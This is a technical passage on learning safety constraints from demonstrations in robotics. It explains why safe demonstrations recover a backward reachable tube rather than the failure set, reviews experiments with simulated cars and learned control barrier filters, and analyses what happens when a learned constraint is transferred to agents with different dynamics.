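Scobee and Sastry avoid choosing the larger set by adding one small constraint at a time, starting with the one that best explains the demonstrations, and stopping when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. They tested this on recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three free cells. A lower threshold would have included more of the obstacle but might also have marked more free cells.

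Another remedy is to demonstrate more tasks. Chou and colleagues had already allowed demonstrations from several tasks, and Kim and colleagues made this central to their method. Qadri and colleagues explain in a remark how it fits their theorem. They replace the demonstrator's visitation distribution with the sum over all K tasks:

ρ_E(s) = Σ_k ρ_k(s)

A safe state now gets a finite score if it is visited in at least one of the tasks. This makes the coverage assumption more realistic, since no single policy has to visit every safe state. Inside the BRT every term is zero, so the sum is zero too. The learned unsafe set is therefore still the BRT if the combined demonstrations cover all safe states. The tasks must share the same states, dynamics and constraint.

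Kim and colleagues demonstrated the benefit in a maze of 100 cells, 36 of them walls, with ten goals along the right-hand edge. A constraint network trained on one task found all the walls but also marked 15 of the 64 free cells as forbidden, including seven of the ten goals. Training a separate network for each task and taking the highest output in each cell raised the number of wrongly marked cells to 33. This method marks a cell as forbidden if any network marks it, so a gap in any of the ten sets of recordings can cause an error. A single network trained on the combined recordings from all tasks classified every cell correctly.

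Choosing the tasks deliberately should achieve the same coverage with fewer demonstrations. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) repeatedly selects start and goal states for which a new demonstration would reduce uncertainty about the constraint.

As long as the demonstrators are safe and have the same dynamics, none of these additional recordings can make the learned unsafe set smaller than the BRT, so Qadri and colleagues call the BRT the best case for ICL. A method can return a smaller set only if it uses something besides the visited states, such as a preference for small constraints or knowledge of which variables matter, or if it makes a mistake, for instance because the network is inaccurate or the learner misses part of the BRT.

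### Earlier doubts about exact recovery

Kim and colleagues did not expect their method to recover the true constraint in general, and called exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems". One of their reasons was that if two constraints differ only in states that the demonstrator never visits, it isn't clear how to choose between them. F and BRT(F) differ only in such states, although Kim and colleagues did not discuss reachability.

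Kim and colleagues also warned about the entropy term that Theorem 4.2 later relied on. A learner with this term visits all reachable states, so the outer loop's objective favours forbidding every state that the demonstrator did not visit. They expected such a constraint to work poorly with a new reward, because the new task might require safe behaviour that the old one did not.

They did find very demanding conditions under which recovery is exact. Their Lemma 3.2 requires as many different demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 500 for a 10-by-10 grid with five actions. Each policy must be optimal for its task, none may be a mixture of the others, and each demonstrator must be able to earn more reward by breaking the constraint.

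The lemma also requires each demonstrator to use every reachable combination of state and action at least occasionally, so a demonstrator that can reach F must sometimes enter it. The lemma can therefore apply to soft constraints, which tolerate some violations, but not to a demonstrator that never fails. This is why it doesn't contradict the result that safe demonstrations can't reveal F.

Kim and colleagues aimed for good behaviour on new tasks rather than exact recovery of the constraint. They proved that if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, a learner that follows the learned constraint will on average be nearly as safe as the demonstrators and earn nearly as much reward. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many demonstrated tasks. The proof assumes that the dynamics stay the same, so it doesn't cover using the constraint on a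 different machine. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2026 that ICL methods of this type still have few theoretical guarantees about how accurately they recover constraints.

### Constraints on actions as well as states

Theorem 4.2 is about constraints that depend only on the state, but many algorithms learn constraints on state-action pairs, which can forbid an action in one state and allow it in another. The same argument applies to pairs. A pair has an infinite score if the learner uses it and the demonstrator never does. This includes every action inside the BRT and any action that would lead into the BRT from outside. The state before such an action is still safe, but the demonstrator never takes the action there.

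Suppose the cart with 4 m/s² brakes can change its braking every 0.1 seconds and is 8.4 m from the wall, moving at 8 m/s. If it coasts for one step, it will be 7.6 m from the wall at the same speed, which is inside the BRT. To stay outside, it has to brake at about 2 m/s² or more during that step. A constraint on states allows the cart to be 8.4 m from the wall at 8 m/s, but a constraint on state-action pairs also forbids it from coasting or braking lightly there.

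At 8 m/s, coasting is forbidden from 8.8 m down to the edge of the BRT at 8 m. Shorter time steps narrow this band. Like the BRT, the band depends on the demonstrator's brakes. With 8 m/s² brakes, the cart could coast throughout the band and still stop in time.

Scobee and Sastry build this reasoning into their model. If a candidate constraint leaves a state with no permitted actions, they also forbid every action that certainly leads to that state. This may leave further states without permitted actions, so they repeat the step until nothing changes. If the candidate is F, the procedure forbids all actions in the rest of the BRT and the actions that lead into it from outside. F and BRT(F) therefore permit the same runs, so the demonstrations are equally likely under both.

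Constraints on actions can also directly include the limits of the demonstrator's machine. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general car model that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may be limited to 100 km/h by the speed limit and to 4 m/s² by its engine. They count both as constraints to infer. The recordings contain no higher speeds or accelerations, and nothing in them shows that one limit comes from the law and the other from the engine.

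## What do experiments recover when the dynamics stay the same?

Theorem 4.2 assumes an exact classifier and a demonstrator that visits every safe state, and real experiments have neither. Qadri and colleagues therefore ran ICL on two simulated cars that differ only in how fast they can drive and turn. They trained a constraint for each car from that car's demonstrations alone and compared it with the car's true BRT.

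### Two cars and a round obstacle

Both cars are variants of the Dubins car, a standard simple model of a vehicle that can't move sideways. The state consists of the position (x, y) and the heading θ, and the dynamics are

dx/dt = (0.6 + v) cos θ + w_x

dy/dt = (0.6 + v) sin θ + w_y

dθ/dt = ω

The car's controls are v and ω. When v is zero, the car rolls at its nominal speed of 0.6. The disturbance can push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. F is a disc of radius 1 around the origin for every heading.

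Unlike the cart, these cars can change speed instantly, so they have no stopping distance. Their BRT is larger than F because the disturbance can push them into the obstacle while they are turning away from it. The table shows how the two cars differ, in the simulation's units of length and time.

| | Agile car | Less agile car |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on v and ω | ±1.5 | ±0.7 |
| Driving speed, 0.6 + v | −0.9 to 2.1 | −0.1 to 1.3 |
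| Time for a quarter turn | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Facing the obstacle in full reverse, against a push of 0.6 | retreats at 0.3 | approaches at 0.5 |

An agile car that faces the obstacle can always back away, because its reversing speed of 0.9 is greater than any push, even a diagonal one of about 0.85. It is in danger only if it is roughly side-on to the obstacle, because it has to turn before it can drive away. A rough calculation suggests that it loses at most about a tenth of a unit during that turn, so its BRT is almost the same as F.

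The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so it has to turn to escape. If it makes a quarter turn in full reverse, a push of 0.6 carries it about 1.2 units towards the obstacle, which is more than the obstacle's radius. Its BRT therefore extends well beyond the obstacle for headings that point towards it. In the same position but facing the other way, the car can drive off at 1.3, faster than any push.

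### What the constraint network learned

Qadri and colleagues trained the demonstrators with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and gave them the obstacle's location. They recorded about 200 demonstrations per car, each with its own start and goal, and ran the multi-task game between learner and constraint for five rounds. The constraint was a small neural network that takes the position and heading and returns a number between −1 and 1. They counted a state as unsafe if the output was above 0.6. In an earlier version of the paper, from January 2025, they used about 150 demonstrations and did not report repeated runs. In the revised version, they averaged the scores over three runs with different random seeds.

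For comparison, they computed each car's true BRT with a Hamilton-Jacobi solver that was given the obstacle. The grid had 200 points for each of the three state variables.

The computed BRT was larger for the less agile car, as expected from the cars' speeds. The learned unsafe set was also larger for that car, and the learned sets resembled the computed ones when plotted. This is the main experimental evidence for the theorem, because the obstacle and the algorithm were the same for both cars. An algorithm that recovered F would have returned the same disc for both.

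Qadri and colleagues also report four scores for how well each learned set matches a reference set:

- Accuracy is the share of all tested states that the network classifies correctly.
- Precision is the share of the states marked unsafe that are unsafe in the reference set.
- Recall is the share of the unsafe states in the reference set that the network marks as unsafe.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

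It isn't clear which reference set the chart uses. According to its caption, the chart compares the learned set with the true failure set, but the text cites it as evidence that the learned sets approximate the BRTs. Both versions of the paper contain this discrepancy.

The choice of reference makes a large difference for the less agile car. Suppose its BRT is twice as large as F and the network recovers the BRT perfectly. All four scores are 1 when measured against the BRT, but measuring against F lowers precision to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, while recall stays at 1. If the caption is right, high precision for this car would therefore be evidence against the theorem. The two references are almost the same for the agile car, so its scores can't show which reading is correct.

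The scores appear only as bars, and neither the text nor the instructions in the code repository, CMU-IntentLab's *ICL-BRT*, gives their values. But the repository includes the demonstrations for both cars and a script that computes the reference BRTs, so anyone with a suitable computer could make both comparisons.

### How far two small cars can support the theorem

The experiment shows that the learned set can change with the demonstrator's dynamics. It is weaker evidence that the learned set is the BRT, because other causes could make the set larger for a less agile car. For example, a policy trained by reinforcement learning may keep a wider margin than necessary, especially when the car is less agile. The classifier would mark the unused margin as unsafe, just as it marks the BRT. The shape of the learned set would help distinguish these explanations, since the BRT extends in front of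 the obstacle only for some headings, while a general margin would surround the obstacle for all headings.

Random disturbances during training could also make the learned set too small. The reference BRT assumes the worst disturbance at every moment, but PPO trains a policy against whatever disturbances the simulator produces. If those are random, the demonstrator can learn to pass through parts of the reference BRT and seldom crash. Its recordings would then mark those parts as safe.

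Qadri and colleagues attribute the classification errors to poor coverage. They limited the number of tasks to about 200 because the inner loop trains a full reinforcement learning model for every task. With three state variables, 200 runs can cover much of the space near the obstacle. Coverage becomes much harder with more variables, so success with this car is weak evidence that the method would work on a walking robot or a drone.

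Other work suggests that constraint inference is much less reliable on harder tasks. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) tested two existing methods on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. For each task, both methods learned from 40 human demonstrations without safety violations.

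In one task, a robot has to reach a series of goals among hazards. Policies trained with the learned constraints had an average safety cost of about 63 per episode, compared with 57 to 61 for PPO without a constraint. A second configuration of one method averaged 43 but varied widely between runs. In a task where the only danger is crossing a boundary, the other method, VICRL, reduced the cost from about 400 to 5.5. It also cut the cost by more than three quarters in two tasks where a car has to press buttons or push an object. But the car barely performed its task, with a reward of −14.1 on the button task, compared with 14.1 for the human demonstrators.

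Papadopoulos and Vouros did not compare the learned constraints with a BRT, so the failures could come from the constraints or from how the policies were trained. Either way, perfectly safe demonstrations were not enough to produce safe and useful behaviour.

### Why agile test systems hide the effect

According to Qadri and colleagues, research on ICL often uses agile systems, which has given the impression that ICL recovers F. For these systems, the BRT is nearly the same as F, so a method that recovers the BRT appears to recover F.

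Many of the tests described so far have this property. The agents on grids have no momentum, and people walking around an obstacle can stop within a step. Even a cart with brakes that slow it at 4 m/s² needs only 12.5 cm to stop from a walking speed of 1 m/s, which is less than the width of one cell on a map with half-metre cells.

These tests can still show whether a method finds an obstacle and whether it marks too much open ground as unsafe, but they can't show which of the two sets it recovers, because both answers are correct. Distinguishing the sets requires an agent that needs a noticeable distance to avoid failure, like the less agile car.

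### Control barrier functions

Yang and Sibai applied the theorem in October 2025 by training a safety filter from demonstrations. A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine. It passes the controller's action through if that action keeps the machine safe, and otherwise replaces it with the most similar safe action. The controller then needs to handle only the task.

Their filter uses a control barrier function (CBF), a function B of the state that is zero or positive in the region where the machine should stay. Assume the dynamics have the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, so that the action a enters linearly. B is a CBF if in every state where the filter operates there is an available action with

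∇B(s) · (f(s) + g(s)a) + α(B(s)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which B changes under the action a. The function α is increasing, and α(0) = 0. B can therefore fall quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all at zero. If B starts at zero or above and the machine always satisfies the condition under a sufficiently smooth controller, B never becomes negative.

If the controller wants to take the action a_ref, the filter solves

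minimise ‖a − a_ref‖ subject to the condition above.

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly enough to do so at every step.

For the cart, the safety value function V*(d, v) = d − v²/(2b) can serve as B inside the safe set. With b = 4 m/s² and α(B) = B, the condition at 8 m/s requires braking of at least 4 − B/2 m/s². At 16 m from the wall, B is 8 and the cart may coast. At the same speed, the minimum braking is 2 m/s² at 12 m, 3 m/s² at 10 m, and the full 4 m/s² at 8 m, on the edge of the BRT. The filter therefore slows the cart gradually instead of braking only at the last moment.

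Setting B to the distance to the wall, d, would not work, because d falls at the rate v however hard the cart brakes. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. At 8 m/s and 6 m from the wall, the left side of the condition is −8 + 6 = −2 for every action, so the filter has no solution. A filter for a machine with momentum therefore needs the BRT and not just F.

Engineers who know F and the dynamics can derive a barrier function from them. They can also train a neural network as a barrier function, which works with more state variables but loses the guarantee. Training requires examples of safe and unsafe states, and states from which failure is unavoidable must be labeled unsafe. By Theorem 4.2, an ideal ICL algorithm produces exactly these labels.

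### Training the filter from demonstrations

The method needs the demonstrations, the machine's dynamics and a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. The reference controller takes the place of the reward, since it shows what the demonstrator would have done without a constraint. Training then repeats the following steps, starting with a constraint and a barrier function that are zero everywhere:

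1. Run the reference controller from random starting states without a filter, and record the states it visits.
2. Label each of these states as unsafe if the current constraint's output is at or above a threshold δ, and as safe otherwise.
3. Train the barrier function to be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Also penalise it if it violates the CBF condition for an action that leads from one safe state to another.
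4. Run the reference controller again, this time with the barrier function as a filter.
5. Retrain the constraint to distinguish the states from step 4 from the demonstrator's states.

In the final round, training stops after step 3 and returns the barrier function. The method resembles the game between learner and constraint, but it uses the filtered controller in place of the learner, so it doesn't have to train a new policy by reinforcement learning in every round.

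To save time, Yang and Sibai usually trained the barrier function only in the last round. In the earlier rounds they used a simple search that simulates a grid of possible actions for a fraction of a second, discards those that end in a state the current constraint forbids, and picks the remaining action closest to the reference controller's. Looking one step ahead is enough in principle when the constraint is the BRT, since every safe state has at least one action that leads to another safe state. It would work poorly if the constraint marked just the obstacle, because the search could then let the cart enter the obstacle's BRT.

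### Results on four systems

Yang and Sibai tested four simulated systems:

- The single integrator is a robot on a plane that sets its velocity directly and must avoid a circular obstacle.
- The inverted pendulum has to balance without leaving a small range of angles and angular velocities.
- The Dubins car drives at a fixed speed of 1 and must steer around a square obstacle with sides of length 2.
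- The quadrotor is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. It starts about 2 units above the ground, tilted by about 72 degrees, and must right itself and fly to a goal without hitting the ground.

The table compares their filter with one trained on labels from the barrier function that produced the demonstrations. A run succeeds if the system reaches its goal in time.

| System | State variables | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
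|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Dubins car | 3 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The Dubins car is the most informative success. It can turn at a rate of at most 1, so its tightest circle has a radius of 1. If it heads straight for the middle of one side of the square, it has to start turning at least 1 unit away, half the width of the obstacle. A filter that reacted only at the obstacle would react much too late. The low collision rate therefore suggests that the learned labels cover much of the BRT. A filter trained on labels that mark only the obstacle would have tested this directly, but the study did not include one.

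For the pendulum, Yang and Sibai also found that the learned constraint correctly marked most states in F as unsafe, and that it marked states from which the pendulum later entered F.

However, the "true" labels mark the region that the demonstrator's barrier function protects, which can be smaller than the safe set, so they do not necessarily match the BRT. For the pendulum, this region is an ellipse that covers about 46 per cent of the permitted range of angles and velocities. A pendulum at rest at an angle of 0.12 is outside the ellipse, although a small constant force would hold it there safely. Matching the performance of these labels shows that the filter works well, but does not show that the constraint matches the exact edge of the BRT.

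Yang and Sibai also compared their method with two earlier ways of training barrier functions from demonstrations. ROCBF labels states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and iDBF labels states as unsafe if they result from actions the demonstrator would probably not have taken. Neither uses a reference controller to identify which states the demonstrator had a reason to enter. On the quadrotor, the collision rate was 75 per cent for ROCBF and 66 per cent for iDBF. On the single integrator, ROCBF had no collisions, but it was so conservative that only 9.8 per cent of runs reached the goal.

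### Where the learned labels fall short

The quadrotor is the clearest failure, with a collision rate of 17.1 per cent compared with 1.5 per cent for true labels. About half of this gap comes from the time-saving search. When Yang and Sibai trained the barrier function in every round instead, the collision rate fell to 9.3 per cent and the success rate rose to 87.6 per cent, but training took about 25 per cent longer. They explain that a coarse grid of actions works less well for a system with more state variables. The rest of the gap may be due to coverage, since the quadrotor had only 60 demonstrations, all starting from nearly the same state. These rates are imprecise, with standard deviations of 6.6 percentage points with the search and 4.1 without it.

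Using the learned constraint without a barrier function was worse. With the one-step search as the filter, the quadrotor crashed in 32.1 per cent of runs. A finer grid with nine times as many actions reduced this to 24.2 per cent but took about seven times as long to run as the barrier function. One likely reason for the crashes is that the search does nothing until the next step would cross the learned boundary, which leaves no room for error in that boundary, while a barrier function limits the approach earlier.

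The single integrator shows the opposite error. It never collided, but it reached the goal less often than with true labels, probably because the learned constraint wrongly marks distant open ground as unsafe, so the filter can block the robot's way to a goal. The drop was only 5.6 percentage points, probably because the task mostly takes the robot close to the obstacle, where coverage was good.

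The results also depend strongly on the threshold δ, which Yang and Sibai set to 0.3 for the pendulum, 0.4 for the Dubins car and 0.6 for the other two systems. At 0.6, an ideal network marks a state as unsafe only if the learner visits it at least four times as often as the demonstrator, but at 0.3, less than twice as often is enough. A lower threshold labels more states as unsafe, which tends to prevent collisions but can also block safe routes.

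They recommend trying several values between 0 and 1 and keeping the one that works best on validation data. If "best" means the fewest collisions, someone must be able to recognise a collision in the validation runs. This is easier than writing down F in advance, but it requires knowledge about failure that the demonstrations don't contain.

### Why the BRT can be more useful on the same machine

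Someone controlling the machine that gave the demonstrations may prefer the BRT to F. F gives little warning, because a collision can become unavoidable well before the cart touches the wall. The BRT's boundary marks the last point at which failure can still be avoided, so a filter can intervene in time.

A learned classifier provides only the boundary, though. Unlike the safety value function, it does not measure how much margin is left or identify which action would increase it. This is one reason to train a barrier function from the labels instead of using the classifier directly.

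The BRT can also make a policy easier to train. Qadri and colleagues argue that knowing the BRT should reduce the number of samples needed to find a good safe policy, because it narrows the search to policies that satisfy the constraint, but they did not measure this. Their Lemma 4.1 implies that the BRT rules out no more policies than F does if the agent must stay safe forever. The advantage over F must therefore come from the learner finding out about mistakes sooner.

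For example, suppose a learner controls the cart in steps of 0.1 seconds and coasts for one step too long, so that the cart is 7.6 m from the wall at 8 m/s. Even if the learner brakes fully from then on, the cart hits the wall about 1.6 seconds later. If only the wall carries a penalty, the learner receives it 16 steps after the mistake, following a period of full braking. It may need many more crashes to learn that the braking was right and the coasting was wrong. If the whole BRT carries a penalty, the learner receives it immediately after the extra step of coasting.

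Qadri and colleagues point out that ICL can also compute a BRT when F is unknown. When F is known and the system has few state variables, as with their cars, a grid solver is better because it is accurate and needs no demonstrations. ICL is attractive when nobody can write F down but a competent operator can avoid it, as with the off-road vehicle that must not flip over.

Qadri and colleagues compare F to a reward function in reinforcement learning and the BRT to a value function. A reward function describes what is good at this moment, while a value function also accounts for what is likely to follow. With a value function, an agent can choose a good action by looking one step ahead, because the long-term consequences are already included. But those consequences depend on how the agent moves, so a value function is harder to reuse when the dynamics change.

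## What happens when an agent with different dynamics uses the constraint?

To use a learned constraint on a new machine, an engineer makes the machine stay out of the learned unsafe set. If the machine must stay out of a set C forever, it must also stay out of every state from which it can't avoid entering C. Qadri and colleagues write the resulting set as g_a(C):

g_a(C) = { s : starting from s, agent a cannot avoid entering C }

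The set g_a(C) includes C itself. The subscript a stands for everything that affects how the agent can move, including its action limits and the disturbances it faces. If C is the failure set F, g_a(C) is the agent's BRT, written BRT_a. If C is the BRT of a demonstrator b, agent a in effect avoids g_a(BRT_b). When this set is larger than BRT_a, agent a gives up states that it could safely use, but it gives up none when the two sets are equal.

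Three of the carts from earlier differ only in their brakes. At 8 m/s, the strong cart (8 m/s²) needs 4 m to stop, the middle cart (4 m/s²) needs 8 m, and the weak cart (2 m/s²) needs 16 m.

### Three transfers

Qadri and colleagues consider agents that share their state variables and equations of motion but have different action limits. Their agile agent can always avoid F, so its BRT is just F. The moderately agile agent has a larger BRT, and the non-agile agent has the largest:

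F = BRT_agile ⊂ BRT_moderate ⊂ BRT_non-agile

They assume that at least one policy satisfies the transferred constraint, and reach three conclusions:

| Demonstrator b | New agent a | Conclusion of Qadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agile | Moderately agile or non-agile | Not over-conservative, because the learned constraint is F |
| Less agile than a | More agile than b | Over-conservative, because a must avoid all of BRT_b |
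| Moderately agile | Non-agile | Over-conservative, because g_a(BRT_b) is a superset of BRT_a |

This part of their paper is analysis only. They did not train a policy for one car under the other car's constraint, and the scripts that CMU-IntentLab published with the paper handle one car at a time.

A moderately agile demonstrator's constraint makes a non-agile agent exactly as cautious as the agent's own BRT would, so the conclusion in the last row is mistaken.

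### Why a less agile agent loses nothing

Suppose that b can do everything a can do, and perhaps more. Then BRT_b lies inside BRT_a, because b could copy any manoeuvre with which a avoids failure. Saoud and Arcak (2023), in *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*, state the general principle for motion in discrete time steps. If an agent can stay in a set forever, it can still do so after its action limits widen or the range of disturbances narrows. An agent in still air therefore counts as more agile than the same agent in gusty wind. The sets are nested:

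F ⊆ BRT_b ⊆ BRT_a

The rest of the argument needs two properties of g_a:

- It preserves inclusion. If C ⊆ D, then g_a(C) ⊆ g_a(D), because an agent that can't avoid C can't avoid a larger set that contains C.
- Applying it twice changes nothing, so g_a(g_a(C)) = g_a(C). From any state outside g_a(C), agent a has a policy that avoids C forever. This policy never enters g_a(C) either, because C would then be unavoidable. The starting state is therefore also outside g_a(g_a(C)).

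Mathematicians call an operation with these two properties a closure operator if the set it returns always contains the original set, as it does for g_a.

Applying g_a to all three nested sets gives

g_a(F) ⊆ g_a(BRT_b) ⊆ g_a(BRT_a)

The set on the left is BRT_a by definition. The set on the right is g_a(g_a(F)), which is also BRT_a because the second application changes nothing. The set in the middle must therefore be BRT_a too:

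g_a(BRT_b) = BRT_a

The derivation shows that g_a(BRT_b) equals BRT_a, so the non-agile robot does not avoid any states from which it could remain safe. Qadri and colleagues correctly note that g_a(BRT_b) is a superset of BRT_a, but they infer from this that the robot will avoid "states from which it could actually remain safe". That does not follow, because the superset relation also holds when the two sets are equal. The equality also follows from their Lemma 4.1, because BRT_b lies between F and BRT_a and so permits agent a the same policies as either.

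For example, suppose the weak cart uses the middle cart's constraint, which forbids d ≤ v²/8. If it starts 17 m from the wall at 8 m/s and brakes fully, it stops 1 m from the wall without entering the forbidden set. If it starts from 15 m at the same speed, it enters the forbidden set even with full braking, 1 m from the wall and moving at 2.8 m/s. To stay out, it must start more than 16 m from the wall, which is its own stopping distance at that speed.

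This equality holds only if the agents must stay safe forever. If the tubes cover only the next second, the weak cart's own tube at 8 m/s extends 7 m from the wall. If the weak cart must instead avoid the middle cart's one-second tube for one second, it has to start at least 11 m from the wall, so the two sets differ. The weak cart still loses no useful states, because at 8 m/s it will eventually hit the wall from anywhere within 16 m.

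An engineer who has the strong cart's learned constraint and a model of the weak cart can therefore compute the weak cart's BRT without knowing F, by running a reachability solver with BRT_b in place of the failure set. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) uses a closely related idea to save time, starting a new BRT computation from an old BRT after conditions change, for example after a quadrotor takes on extra mass and loses some of its effective control authority. The paper proves that this gives the exact answer when the failure set grows, because the old value function is then nowhere lower than the new one. The old value function is also nowhere lower than the new one when control authority shrinks.

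Even when a transferred constraint does not worsen the final policy, it can make training harder because penalties for mistakes arrive later. Suppose the weak cart is 15 m from the wall at 8 m/s, where it can no longer stop in time, and brakes fully. With its own BRT as the constraint, it receives a penalty immediately. With the strong cart's constraint, it receives the penalty after about 2.85 seconds, only 0.15 seconds before it hits the wall, so the learner gets hardly more warning than it would with F as the constraint.

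### A more agile agent inherits the demonstrator's caution

Now suppose the new agent a is the more agile one. The demonstrator could stay outside BRT_b forever, so a can do so too by using the same actions. Staying outside BRT_b therefore doesn't force a to avoid any further states:

g_a(BRT_b) = BRT_b

Together with the previous result, this means that when one agent can do everything the other can, the new agent in effect avoids the BRT of the less agile one. If the demonstrator is less agile, the new agent unnecessarily avoids every state in BRT_b that lies outside BRT_a.

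Under the weak cart's constraint, the strong cart has to stay more than 16 m from the wall at 8 m/s, although 4 m would be enough. Suppose the strong cart starts 17 m from the wall at 8 m/s and has to stop 1 m from it without speeding up. With its own BRT as the constraint, it can coast for 1.5 seconds and brake for one second, taking 2.5 seconds in total. Under the weak cart's constraint, it has to slow down gently for most of the way and takes about 3.3 seconds.

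Other tasks become impossible under the weak cart's constraint. Suppose the strong cart has to pass a sensor 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s. It can do so and still stop with 2 m to spare, but the constraint requires it to be more than 4 m from the wall at that speed.

Some starting states also become infeasible. A strong cart that starts 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s can stop 6 m short of it. But this state is inside the weak cart's BRT, so the strong cart violates the constraint from the start, and no policy can satisfy it. A planner that treats the constraint as absolute returns no plan, even though braking would be safe. Qadri and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a feasible policy exists, and they name infeasibility as a further limitation of simple transfer.

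Similarly, if the demonstrator's BRTs around two neighbouring obstacles meet, the constraint closes the gap between them, even for a robot that could easily drive through. Derajić describes a related effect in crowds, the freezing robot problem, in which a planner that allows for the worst case may find no permitted way forward.

If the failure set is known, an engineer can remove this excess caution by recomputing the BRT. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) treats control and disturbance limits as parameters of the BRT, so that a robot can update its BRT when these limits change during operation. In one example, a vehicle whose maximum turning rate varies evades a pursuer that can turn at up to 3 radians per second. With ICL, however, the failure set is unknown, so an engineer cannot tell from the weak cart's BRT alone which states in it would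 be safe for the strong cart.

### When the transferred constraint is dangerous

A less agile agent loses nothing by using the learned constraint if it plans far enough ahead, but using the constraint can be dangerous if the agent only checks its present state.

An exact BRT_b contains F, so a planner that keeps the new agent out of BRT_b at all future times also keeps it out of F. This holds whatever the agent's brakes are like, provided that the planner uses a correct model of the agent and finds a plan. The weak cart's planner would make the cart start braking more than 16 m from the wall, because braking any later would take it into the forbidden set.

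A filter that checks only the present state can't detect this. Suppose the weak cart is 10 m from the wall and moving toward it at 8 m/s. The strong cart's constraint forbids only the last 4 m at this speed, so the filter lets the weak cart continue. But the weak cart needs 16 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid hitting the wall. If the filter brakes fully at 4 m, the cart hits the wall at 6.9 m/s.

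The one-step search that Yang and Sibai used as a filter works in principle on the demonstrator's own machine, but it can fail on a weaker one. Near the edge of the strong cart's BRT, the weak cart may have no action that keeps it outside that set.

A control barrier function intervenes earlier, but still too late for the weak cart. Derajić explains that whether a barrier function is valid depends on the actions available to a particular machine. With the strong cart's barrier function, B = d − v²/16, and α(B) = B, the filter requires braking of at least 8 − B m/s² at 8 m/s. It therefore allows the weak cart to coast at 12 m, where even full braking would leave it hitting the wall at 4 m/s. At 10 m, the filter requires 2 m/s², which is the weak cart's maximum braking. If the cart is any closer at the same speed, it cannot brake hard enough to satisfy the filter.

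Engineers often let such a filter violate its condition, with a penalty, so that it always returns some action. Derajić points out that the safety guarantee applies only while the filter satisfies the condition. On the weak cart, the filter would still return an action, but that action could not prevent the collision.

Planners can make the same mistake if their plans are too short. Many robots use model predictive control, which plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first action and plans again. Suppose the weak cart is 12 m from the wall at 8 m/s and plans one second ahead. If it brakes fully, it will be 5 m from the wall at 6 m/s when the plan ends. The strong cart's constraint permits this state because it requires only 2.25 m at that speed, but the weak cart needs 9 m to stop. The strong cart can stop from 8 m/s within a one-second plan, but the weak cart takes four seconds.

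Derajić describes two ways to make short plans safe. The simpler is to require each plan to end with the robot at rest outside F, which makes the robot move slowly if the plans are short. The other is to require each plan to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe forever. The complement of the strong cart's BRT contains only such states for the strong cart, but not for the weak one. For the weak cart, the right set is the complement of g_a(BRT_b), which an engineer can compute from the learned constraint and the cart's dynamics. Using this set would also repair the filter.

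A test with real objects shows what such a failure might look like. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) used a filter meant to prevent spills from three bags of M&Ms that differed in colour and dynamics. With the brown bag, the filter began to override the recorded motion but did not prevent a spill. The paper suggests that the bag's different dynamics may be the reason. The filter relied on a learned model of how the scene changes, not on ICL, so this is evidence about the danger of changed dynamics in general.

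### Learning errors and different bodies

The guarantee for planners holds only if the learned set contains F. An exact BRT always contains F, but a neural network's approximation may miss part of it, especially among states that the training runs never visited. Derajić notes that a small error on the training or test data does not guarantee a small error between the sampled states or outside their range.

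Suppose the strong cart never exceeds 8 m/s during training, and the new cart has the same brakes but can reach 12 m/s. At 12 m/s, the correct edge of the BRT is 9 m from the wall. The network has no data at this speed, so it might keep the edge at 4 m, and a filter would then allow the new cart to travel at 12 m/s only 5 m from the wall. The network might also classify parts of the wall as safe at that speed, in which case even a planner that accounts for the whole future could cause a collision.

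Derajić's networks avoid this last error by design. They start from the measured distance to the obstacles and can only subtract from it, so they never classify a represented obstacle as safe, however inaccurate they are. But they need the obstacles as an input, and in ICL the failure set is unknown.

Some errors in the learned constraint matter less after transfer to a weaker agent, because the derivation above works for any set that contains F and lies inside BRT_a, not just for an exact BRT_b. If the network puts the strong cart's edge at 6 m instead of 4 m at 8 m/s, the error doesn't restrict the weak cart, which has to stay more than 16 m away anyway. But if the network adds the same 2 m margin at every speed, it restricts the weak cart unnecessarily at low speeds. At 1 m/s, the weak cart could safely approach to just over 0.25 m, but the learned constraint keeps it more than 2 m away.

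Constraints on state-action pairs cause a further problem when the new agent has actions that the demonstrator lacked. Suppose the algorithm learned such a constraint from the middle cart, and the strong cart then uses it. Braking at 8 m/s² appears in neither the demonstrations nor the learner's runs, since both used the middle cart's brakes. The classifier was therefore never trained on this action, and if it happens to classify the action as forbidden, the strong cart can't use its full brakes in an emergency.

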